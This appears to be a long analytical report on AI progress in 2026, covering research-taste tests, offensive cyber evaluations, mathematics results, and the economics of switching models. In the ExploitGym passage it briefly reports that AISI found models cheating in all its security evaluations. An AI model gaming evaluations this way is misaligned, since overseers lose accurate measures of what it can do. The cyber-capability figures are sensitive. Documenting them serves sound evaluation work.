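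His other main example is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn designed it to separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming, so the model being tested writes no code. The model proposes an experiment, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports the results. The model then interprets them and chooses the next experiment. It can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip used to train AI, within five days. The eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data and fine-tuning models.

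Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. The best human attempt at each task was the baseline. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.7 (0.8 to 3.8) on the seven tasks it did not refuse. These intervals overlap so much that the test doesn't show which of the two models is better.

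The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when the same runs are measured by how good the final result was, regardless of how much computing it took, performance doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth over two months | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to match a given score | 3.0 months | 59% | 16-fold |
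| Quality of the final result | 14.6 months | 10% | 1.8-fold |

The rates can differ so much because further gains usually become harder during a run. Suppose an older model takes all 40 hours of a run to reach a score of 1.0, while a newer one reaches 1.0 in 20 hours but gets only to 1.1 by the end. The newer model is twice as efficient, but its final result is only 10% better. A laboratory short of chips would value the efficiency gain, but someone who runs a single project and looks only at the result could reasonably call the release a small step.

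TasteVal also supports Todd's argument less than it seems to. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results, and they gave the models the problem to solve. They did not test the part of research taste that is hardest to check, which is choosing a problem worth solving. TasteVal shows rapid progress in designing experiments when each one returns a score, while *IdeaTaste* and TASTE deal with decisions that researchers make before they have any results.

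Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish, Newsroom America reports. One obstacle is the size of the tests required. If models' agreement with researchers on TASTE rose by 10 points a year and a new model came out every two months, each release would add about 1.7 points. An evaluator would need more than 6,000 pairs of proposals to detect a gain that small between two models tested separately, and experienced researchers would have to read and discuss every pair.

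## Security, mathematics and other specialised work with large gains

In the spring of 2025 ZeroPath, a start-up whose software finds security flaws, reported that new models had almost stopped improving its product. A year later, a new model seemed to bring a larger jump in security than in any other field.

ZeroPath's tool reads a company's code and lists the flaws an attacker could use. The start-up judged each new model by an internal benchmark and by whether it helped the developers find new bugs. In 2024 ZeroPath replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in parts of the tool, and scores on the benchmark soon approached the maximum. The next two versions of Sonnet brought a small gain and then a smaller one. No other release made a significant difference, and OpenAI's early reasoning models did worse than the October 2024 Sonnet at the tool's main job. The tool kept improving only because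 of ordinary engineering.

Nobody outside the company could check these tests, though founders of other AI start-ups described the same experience. The tests may also have understated how much the models improved. A benchmark that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly saturated left little room for its successors to score higher, and a harness that suited older models may not have suited the reasoning models. ZeroPath hadn't tried GPT-4.5 because it cost too much.

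Security engineers at large companies already get more warnings than they can handle, so ZeroPath told the models to report only flaws that an attacker could reach in a live system. The models followed this instruction only sometimes and kept listing "potential" problems. A model can get much better at understanding code and still be no more useful if it reports so many false alarms that the real flaws are hard to find.

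In 2025, the security firm Forescout found that 55% of the models it tested failed basic research into software flaws and 93% failed to build a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw). About a year later, in 2026, every model it tested completed the research tasks and half could build exploits unaided, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. The figures measure how many models could do these basic tasks, not how good the best models had become.

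Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely helped in security tests, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the testing firm Irregular found that newer models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious and previously unknown flaws in open-source software with little or no prompting, Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026).

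### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

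Mythos Preview finished the simulation in three of ten attempts and Opus 4.6 in none, a difference that could have been luck. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 21% of the time. But AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts, and a gap of six to none would appear by chance only about 1% of the time. The newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had finished before.

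OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement. It finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished it six times, but that is not clearly better, since equally good models would differ by at least that much 37% of the time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts the two models among the largest jumps in security ability since the Institute began testing.

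AISI also measures time horizons for security tasks, much as METR does for software, but focuses on an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, estimated that horizons were doubling roughly every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A study by Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

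Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends, but AISI could not measure by how much because it had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and none longer than 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Both were limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, a limit AISI keeps low so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

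The simulated networks are easier targets than a well-run company's network. They have no staff defending them, and a model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap both in finding flaws and in exploiting them. In a June review for Epoch AI, Ho found that the public evidence clearly supported only the claim about exploiting them.

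Ho and his colleagues combined about 15 security benchmarks into one score for exploiting flaws, using a modified version of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some people had thought the two models were equal because several evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

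This is the best evidence for treating security as a special case. Todd reported that outside estimates placed Mythos Preview on the existing trend on the general index. The release therefore brought several months of extra progress at exploiting flaws, but apparently no more than the usual progress overall.

Models' ability to find flaws in source code was harder to assess because there was no unsaturated benchmark for it in June, so Ho counted published flaws instead. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of flaws rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the same organisations disclosed around 1,500 such flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

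Much of that rise could come from searching more. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits. If a company searches its code five times as often as before and finds three times as many flaws in total, it finds fewer flaws per search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget, which is plausible because Opus 4.6 found 500 in February.

The best-known test case is curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data. In late 2025 a researcher scanned it with ZeroPath's and other AI tools, and the project fixed nearly 170 issues as a result. Mythos Preview later found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test* (Walker, 2026) concludes that the harness around a model matters more than the model, though Walker expects Mythos to bring a substantial incremental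 gain.

The comparison is unfair to Mythos because the earlier tools had already helped to remove many of the problems from the code it searched. ZeroPath also sells a harness. Walker's other evidence comes from ZeroPath too, which tested Opus 4.6 without a harness. When shown single pieces of code and asked for flaws, the model found about 28.5% of them, with a very high number of false alarms and results that changed from run to run. Anthropic got impressive work from the same model, so a company that used it in a simple set-up could well have made the same complaint that ZeroPath made in 2025.

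Ho thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws probably comes from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. A model that can build a working exploit can test whether a suspected flaw is real, which could save a lot of work. Suppose two models each find ten real flaws, so they score the same on a count of flaws found, but the older one also reports 90 false ones and the newer one only ten. If an engineer needs an hour to check each report, the older model's list takes 100 hours and the newer one's takes 20.

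### Later releases and harder tests

Mythos 5 added much less than Mythos Preview had two months earlier. On a private Anthropic benchmark of finding flaws in open-source code, Mythos Preview made the program crash in 76.7% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 80%. On CyScenarioBench, a test of long, multi-stage operations, the score rose from 29.2% to 36.7%. Anthropic says the later Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5. A security team with access to all three would have noticed a much larger improvement from Mythos Preview than from either of the later models.

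When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, only a small group could use a model that could finish The Last Ones. Other companies had caught up by midsummer. In July, a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that four publicly released closed models had finished it, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. The open-weight model Kimi K3 finished it in one of ten (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

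GPT-6 Astra brought another large gain in September. Irregular compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests, including FrontierCyber, which uses current, real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The success rates below come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
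| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: flaw research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

The size of the gain varies from row to row. Sol already solved most of the network tasks, so Astra could add only six points there, while the elite tasks were too hard to show a difference between the models. Scores for avoiding detection hardly improved, although they had plenty of room to rise. Sol also did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard tasks, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty didn't match how hard the tasks were for Sol.

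Public security tests have become less informative since 2025. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says its agents surpassed every public benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that the company considered the benchmarks "useless" by the end of 2025. Small leads on such tests mean little. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that a security version of GPT-5.5 overtook Mythos 5 on CyberGym in June, but Ho had already judged that benchmark essentially saturated.

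Models have more room to improve on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws, but less than their scores suggest. Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the tasks and Sol on 30.3%, but the makers estimate that only 60 to 70% of the flaws allow the required result. If the share is 65%, Astra solved about 65% of the possible tasks and Sol about 47%. AISI also found in July that models had cheated in all its security evaluations, so some scores may overstate what the models can do.

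Newer tests are harder. Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, from July, measures how well models find flaws in application code, which helps fill the gap Ho noted. Its score combines the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. GPT-5.6 Sol led with 35.58, so later models have plenty of room to improve.

In *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026), ZeroPath tested whether GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 could find and exploit an unknown flaw in some of the most important software on the internet, including web servers, databases and the Firefox browser. Neither model succeeded in any of its 19 runs, even against versions from 2010 and 2015. Opus 5 refused in ten of its runs, so it made at most nine real attempts.

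In Irregular's tests two months later, Astra did find and exploit unknown flaws in real products, including a widely deployed database system. Irregular says this ability did not extend to fully hardened targets. OpenAI, citing expert-led assessments, says that Astra without its safeguards could break into hardened browsers. The two companies may define "hardened" differently. Customers cannot use the model for such work because the version on sale refuses to do it.

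### Other fields in the same release

Astra improved most in fields other than security. OpenAI's launch table compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol in dozens of fields, and this selection includes some of the largest and smallest gains. All scores are out of 100.

| Work tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading printed music (string quartets) | 19 | 84 | 65 |
| Scientific work on a command line | 22.4 | 64.6 | 42.2 |
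| Working out what a program does without its source code | 55.9 | 88.0 | 32.1 |
| Professional automation tasks | 18.1 | 41.4 | 23.3 |
| Moving databases | 42.7 | 63.9 | 21.2 |
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83.0 | 97.6 | 14.6 |
| Exploiting known flaws (ExploitGym) | 30.3 | 42.4 | 12.1 |
| Design tasks | 47.4 | 50.0 | 2.6 |
| Medicinal chemistry | 47.4 | 49.3 | 1.9 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |
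| Life sciences | 59.9 | 60.3 | 0.4 |

OpenAI chose the benchmarks and reports each model's best score at any effort setting, and Astra belongs to a more expensive tier than Sol. These are reasons to doubt the exact size of the gains, but they give little reason to think that only security improved. If it had, OpenAI would have struggled to find benchmarks in other fields that showed gains.

Long-run growth rates also show that models were not improving much faster at security than at other software work. AISI calculates that METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Its own estimate of the doubling time for security, before Mythos Preview, was 4.7 months. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap between the rates means little.

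Some of the progress in security seems to be a by-product of general progress. Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for security and attributes its skill there to general gains. However, Mythos 5.1, the company's best model for security, was substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's security tests.

### What models added in mathematics

In the matched test of three generations described earlier, performance improved even more in mathematics than in security, though the test had only 12 mathematics problems. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a single release also brought a large gain, with the failure rate falling sevenfold from 17% for Sol to 2.4% for Astra. But these problems have known answers, so new theorems are stronger evidence that a model can do something its predecessors could not.

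Two of Astra's results concern the gaps between prime numbers. Primes grow rarer as numbers get larger, but fairly close pairs keep appearing. For more than a decade, the best proof showed that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and Astra then helped to lower it to 186. Astra also improved one term of a bound, unchanged for more than 80 years, on unusually large gaps between primes.

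People clearly contributed to the first result. Stadlmann had just improved the bound that Astra beat, and OpenAI says the model "helped establish" the new one. This makes it hard to divide the credit between the model and the mathematicians working with it. It is also hard to compare the result with those of earlier models, which may have had less help or none.

Epoch AI's test on unsolved Erdős problems, described earlier, allows a cleaner comparison because every model worked under the same conditions. Only Astra solved any of the 68 problems, and it solved two. People chose the problems and expressed them in Lean, but the model had to supply the proof. Astra was a large gain over earlier releases for someone who wanted one of those two problems solved, but it added nothing for the other 66.

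Theoretical computer science belongs with mathematics here because its results are also theorems, for example about how many steps a computer needs to solve a problem. Formal software verification uses the same kind of proof for a practical purpose. Someone states a property that a program should have, such as never crashing on any input of a certain size, and then proves that the program has it, in a form that a computer can check. People still have to choose the right property, because a correct proof of the wrong one doesn't help the customer.

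### Why these fields gain so much

A computer can test whether an exploit works on a fresh copy of the software, and a proof checker can verify a formal mathematical proof. In cryptography, a researcher who claims that a cipher is weaker than its designers intended can test the claim on small cases with known answers. Companies can use such checks as rewards in reinforcement learning. The checks are just as valuable after training, because they let a user run a model many times and ignore the failures.

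If a model succeeds with probability *p* in each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose an older model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a newer one once in 100. If someone tries each model once, both will almost certainly fail. With 100 attempts each, the older model has about a 10% chance of solving it and the newer one about 63%. Without an automatic check, an expert would have to read up to 100 answers to find a correct one, which might take longer than solving the problem by hand.

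Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may make the same mistake every time. Models can also search within one long attempt by trying an approach, testing it and going back. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose by a roughly equal amount each time the computing budget grew by the same factor, and the researchers saw no plateau. People with hard problems can therefore buy better results if a solution is worth the money.

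In mathematics and security, one success can be worth the cost of many failed attempts. Astra's run through the Erdős problems cost about $10,000 for each problem it solved. A university might pay that for a theorem, which needs proving only once, and a software company might pay as much to learn of a critical flaw before an attacker does. A translation agency, however, would not pay for a model that translated only 3% of its documents correctly.

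Many of these tasks also have a threshold below which a model is nearly useless. An incomplete proof doesn't establish a theorem, for example, although a mathematician may learn something from it. In the July test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress. But it achieved full control over what the target program does, the highest level of success, on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on 20.

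Progress looks more sudden than it is when a task counts only if it is completed. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22, a substantial but ordinary-looking improvement. Completed attacks rose from none in ten to three in ten. Someone who cares only about the finished result may see no benefit from several releases and then a large one from the next, even if the underlying ability grew steadily. ZeroPath's experience may partly reflect a similar threshold, because a tool has to keep false alarms low enough to be useful.

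These features do not guarantee a gain from the next model. ZeroPath's hardest test has all of them, yet neither model tested succeeded once. DeepSWE scores rose by only 1.4 points between Sol and Astra, though code is usually easy to test. Reading printed music improved enormously even though it involves no long search and no single result of great value. Quick checking probably matters most, because companies can use it to train models. Long searches, valuable successes and thresholds help explain why customers notice the improvement.

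### Other work of the same kind

Making software run faster closely fits this pattern. A computer can measure the speed and check that the output is unchanged, a model can try hundreds of versions, and a company that runs the program on thousands of machines needs only one good version. Moving a large database also fits if the company has thorough tests, because a migration that loses a few records may be worse than none. Some chip design tasks fit as well, such as arranging components so that signals travel faster, because a simulator can compare the results before anyone builds the chip.

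A new model can also bring large gains outside computing when one success is enough and is easy to check. Someone who wants to overturn a patent may need just one older document that describes the same invention. A model can search a vast number of documents in many languages, and a patent lawyer can read the best candidate in an hour. If a new model finds a document that its predecessor missed, the client may save millions. Contract review is different because the lawyer needs to know that the model has found every serious problem, and no quick check can confirm that.

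Drug discovery requires a long search, and a single success is enormously valuable, but candidates often cannot be checked quickly. A computer can score a molecule in seconds, and a model can learn to produce molecules that score well, but only laboratory work and trials in patients can establish whether a molecule is a safe and effective medicine. A newer model might therefore propose better candidates for years before anyone could be sure they were better.

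## When users switch to a newer model and when it is worth the price

Lewis suggested that what people will pay for an upgrade measures what it is worth to them. Records of what developers buy seem to support opposite conclusions. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026), a November article on data from the software company Vercel, reported that models now have a half-life of only six weeks and that most AI traffic runs on models less than two months old. But a month earlier, The Information had reported that leading-edge models were losing their appeal to developers.

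Both can be true because a new model is not always a leading one. Much of the traffic that moved in the summer and autumn of 2026 went to cheap new models.

### Tokens, requests and dollars

Vercel's AI Gateway passes requests from developers' programs to models from many companies. Vercel counts the tokens and values them at list prices. The table shows how much went to open-weight models, which are usually cheaper than closed ones.

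| Data from | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | 71.5% | nearly 25% |

The figures up to July come from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*, the August figures from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and the September figures from Vercel's *Best AI models for developers in 2026* (2026). In the June data, Vercel counted only the models that four developers, including DeepSeek, served themselves. If it later counted more widely, part of the rise comes from that change.

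DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a budget model, processed nearly half of the gateway's tokens in September but accounted for 2.6% of spending. Its predecessor, V4 Flash, was the most-used model in July. When customers move from one version of a budget model to the next, much of the gateway's traffic shifts to a new model without anyone buying a frontier model. That alone could produce both a short half-life and a shrinking share for the leading models.

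Closed models still accounted for about three-quarters of spending in September. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) found that in June Anthropic received at least 72% of spending in each kind of work where mistakes have serious consequences, such as coding agents and back-office agents. Developers were paying for expensive models but using them for a small part of their traffic.

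Agents account for a larger share of tokens than of requests. An agent may reread its own work hundreds of times, so one long job can use more tokens than thousands of short questions. By April, requests in which a model called a tool made up 22% of the requests on Vercel's gateway but 59% of the tokens. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models, agents' share of tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026, according to the company's *State of AI, 2026* (2026).

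A company's share can fall while use of its models grows. OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. A company whose share fell by 90% over that year would have processed more than four times as many tokens per week at the end as at the start.

The Information lists OpenRouter and "llm tokens" among its article's topics, so the article probably uses this kind of evidence. *Model release exhaustion* (Tunguz, 2026) has a longer series from the same marketplace. Tunguz counted a popular model as near the frontier if its score on Artificial Analysis's index was within 10% of that week's best. Such models had 17.5% of the tokens in the thirteen weeks from early November 2025 and 14.6% in the thirteen weeks to late May 2026. Their share fell, but they had never had most of this traffic.

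In one week of August, six models processed about 80% of the tokens in OpenRouter's rankings. Their average score was 77% of the best available score, and their average price was 2.5% of Claude Fable 5's. Points on an index may not represent equal amounts of ability, so the score doesn't mean these models could do 77% of the work. Tunguz notes that the rankings leave out requests customers send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

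Some of that direct spending shows up in company bills, which the payments company Ramp uses to estimate which models 70,000 businesses use. Willison (2026) quotes Ramp's breakdown of their spending on Anthropic's models in July. Opus 4.8, then about two months old, had 28%, and the more expensive Fable 5 had 8%. Sonnet 4.6 had 8.3%, more than twice the share of its successor, Sonnet 5. Opus 4.6, released in February, had 6.9%, four times the share of Opus 4.7, released in April. These businesses switched more slowly than they would have with a six-week half-life. Some may have skipped Opus 4.7, which also had the smallest ECI gain of the Opus line, while others probably used it before moving to Opus 4.8.

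### Who publishes the figures

Vercel, which sells a routing layer for models, advises developers to treat a model as a replaceable part and to own the routing layer above it. It charges no markup on tokens but earns money from the rest of its developer platform. OpenRouter charges customers a fee of roughly 5% of their spending, according to Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three*. Both companies benefit when developers think they need many models, and both attract customers who want to switch easily. Firms with a single supplier probably switch models less often than these customers do.

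Ramp sells companies tools to control their spending. Tunguz, a venture investor, writes that more of his portfolio companies now default to small or open models, so falling prices help his investments. The Information sells news subscriptions and has less at stake, though it also benefits from striking headlines.

Olivia Moore, an investor at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in August 2026 that many tasks show diminishing returns. Her firm backs both start-ups that buy access to models and companies that develop them, so its financial interests could bias her view in either direction. Her remark is consistent with the flat results on easy work described earlier, but it is an investor's judgement about unspecified tasks, so it doesn't establish which tasks have stopped improving or how many.

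### Why switching is weak evidence of quality

People often change models without comparing them. A coding tool may make a new model the default, or a company may remove the old one, as OpenAI did in ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. LLM Reference's *Vercel AI Gateway* (2026) lists 67 retired models on that gateway, alongside 234 available ones. Customers may have little control over these changes. Within four days of its launch in June, Fable 5 was drawing 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Anthropic then suspended it to comply with a US export-control directive, and every user lost access until July.

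Price also affects how much a model is used, even when its quality stays the same. Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) records that in August the company offered GPT-5.6 Sol at half price through its gateway. A higher price can slow the adoption of a better model. In Vercel's data for May, the more expensive Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for only 7% of its model family's tokens, while Gemini 3.0 Flash kept 90%, according to Host Hunters' *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). However, customers had also had less time to try the newer model.

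Some of the early traffic to a new model is curiosity. a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* describes teams that test each release to see whether it solves their problem better, often find that it doesn't really, and leave. Vercel's figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 fit this pattern. In its first two weeks, 18.1% of paying teams tried the model, but about four in ten of those who used it in the first week did not return in the second. Among September releases, GPT-6 Luna, one of the cheapest, had the highest return rate, at 64.8%. Return rates are better evidence of a model's usefulness than first-week traffic, although a team may also come back just to finish its tests.

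The work of retesting keeps people on old models even when a new one would be better. A firm may have spent weeks adjusting its prompts and checks to how one model behaves. OpenAI asks users of GPT-6 Sol to read its migration notes before they move to GPT-6.1 Sol, so even a small version update can take work.

A team can change its most-used model without replacing the old one. Nearly half the teams on Vercel's gateway changed their most-used model in September, but teams that have processed at least a billion tokens since December have used 42 models on average. Such a team can send enough additional routine work to a cheap model to make it the most-used, while also using an expensive model more than before.

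Users who compare models directly avoid some of these problems, but what they learn depends on the tasks they try. Steve Jones, who writes about databases, says in *Today's AI* (way0utwest, 2026) that Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5, 4.6 and 5 have seemed much the same to him, and that even the cheaper Haiku is often good enough. He also says he picks focused tasks and doesn't let the models work freely on large ones. His account is good evidence that someone with similar work can buy the cheaper model, but it has little bearing on work he has never given to a model.

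### The cost of an accepted result

A buyer needs to compare prices after allowing for failures and for the time spent checking. A simple rule does this:

cost per accepted result = (price per attempt + checking cost) / success rate

If a model succeeds half the time, a user needs two attempts on average and has to pay for and check each one. The table applies the rule to two invented cases.

| Task and model | Price per attempt | Checking cost | Success rate | Cost per accepted result |
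|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, older model | $0.10 | $1 | 90% | $1.22 |
| Easy task, newer model | $0.50 | $1 | 93% | $1.61 |
| Hard task, older model | $2 | $20 | 20% | $110 |
| Hard task, newer model | $10 | $20 | 50% | $60 |

On both tasks, the newer model costs five times as much per attempt, but only 36% more once checking is included. It is therefore worth its price only if it succeeds at least 36% more often. That is impossible on the easy task, where the older model already succeeds 90% of the time. Even a newer model that never failed would cost $1.50 per accepted result, compared with $1.22 for the older one. On the hard task, the newer model would only have to raise the success rate from 20% to just over 27%.

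The rule assumes that the user can try again, that each attempt has the same chance of success, and that a failed attempt does no damage. It also assumes that checking is always accurate and costs the same for good and bad work. In practice, failures tend to repeat. If the older model can never do a certain task, more attempts only add to the bill, and users can't tell this from its success rate on other tasks.

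Many people do a failed task by hand instead of retrying. If the work by hand costs *h*, an attempt costs *a*, checking costs *c* and the success rate is *p*, the average cost per task is *a* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*. This can change which model is cheaper for the easy task. The newer model costs 40 cents more per attempt but saves the user from doing three tasks in a hundred by hand, so it is cheaper if the manual work costs more than about $13 per task.

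By the same formula, using a model saves money only if doing the task by hand costs more than the model's cost per accepted result, (*a* + *c*)/*p*. For the hard task, that cost is $110 with the older model and $60 with the newer one. If the task takes $80 of someone's time, the older model would lose money, while the newer one would save an average of $10 per task. If the task costs $200 by hand, the older model saves $18 on average and the newer one saves another $52, so the upgrade is worth more to firms whose tasks are expensive to do by hand.

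Errors that slip through the check can matter more than the price of tokens. If checking misses a share *m* of wrong answers and each missed error costs *L*, the cost per correct result is

(*a* + *c* + *m*(1 − *p*)*L*) / *p*

If the check misses one wrong answer in ten, the newer model becomes cheaper on the easy task once a missed error costs more than about $109. At $200 per missed error, a correct result costs $3.44 with the older model and $3.12 with the newer one. Three extra points of accuracy may therefore be worth paying for in invoices but not in drafts of internal notes. The calculation assumes that both models' errors are equally easy to spot. If the newer model's mistakes are more plausible, the check will miss more of them and the advantage may disappear.

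### Current prices and measured costs

The last column gives the cost of the agent job from the earlier example, in which the model reads 500,000 tokens and writes 50,000.

| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $6.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra (its predecessor) | $10 | $50 | $7.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $3.00 |
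| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $1.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.21 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.08 |

The more it costs to have a person check the work, the less these price differences matter. Suppose GPT-6.2 Sol succeeds at the example job half the time. If checking costs $50, GPT-6.2 Astra is worth its price if it succeeds at least 54% of the time. If checking costs $10, Astra must succeed at least 70% of the time. If a program checks the work for free, Astra would have to succeed four times as often as Sol, which is impossible here, so running Sol again is cheaper. But on a problem that Sol solves once in 1,000 attempts and Astra once in 100, Astra would be cheaper even with free checking.

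Models also differ in how many tokens they use per task, so measured cost per task is a better guide than the price list. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens are only 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra's, yet OpenAI reported that it cost less than a third as much on Agents' Last Exam. Most of that saving must have come from using fewer tokens.

Argo-Bench, the simulated delivery business, gives measured costs for a new model, its predecessor and a cheaper rival. The last column below includes $5 for checking and uses the score as a success rate, which is only roughly right because many tasks give partial credit.

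| Model | Score | Cost per task | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51.8 | $3.74 | $16.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.3 | $2.08 | $40.92 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.5 | $0.49 | $11.09 |

Sonnet 5.5 costs 80% more per task than Sonnet 5 but less than half as much per accepted result, so a customer who compared only the cost per task would wrongly reject the upgrade. GPT-6.1 Sol is cheaper still. Sonnet 5.5 scores slightly higher than GPT-6.1 Sol, but that would justify its price only if the difference is not due to chance and checking costs more than about $70 per attempt.

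A more expensive model can perform worse. On DeepsecBench, Vercel's test of how well models find security flaws, GPT-6 Sol scored 40.91 for $12.76, while GPT-6 Astra scored 37.79 for $63.70. GPT-6 Luna scored 21.05 for $0.51. Luna would be a sensible choice for a first pass over a large body of code, if checking its false alarms doesn't take engineers too long.

Sometimes the best choice is to wait for prices to fall. According to *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026), the price of a given level of benchmark performance is falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, it falls by almost a third in two months. Someone who can't quite justify paying for a frontier model today may be able to get the same ability from a budget model within the year, though tests of old abilities tend to overstate how well cheap models do on unfamiliar work.

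### A test on one's own work

A team can choose between two models for a particular job by running its own tests, without a public benchmark. Vercel recommends building a test set from requests the application actually handles, including routine examples, difficult cases, invalid inputs and failures of the tools the model depends on. It also recommends counting severe failures separately, because a model that usually succeeds but occasionally deletes a customer's records needs different controls from one whose errors are easy to undo.

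A useful test can be small:

1. Collect 50 to 100 recent tasks, and decide beforehand what an acceptable result looks like. Include tasks that the old model failed or that nobody gave it because they seemed too hard. Otherwise the test leaves out the work on which a new model is most likely to help.
2. Run both models on every task with the same harness, the same tools and the effort setting that would be used in practice. Let each run change only a copy of the real data.
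3. Remove the models' names, shuffle the results and have the usual reviewer accept or reject each one. Record the reviewer's minutes as well as the bill.
4. Divide each model's total cost, including the reviewer's time, by its number of accepted results.

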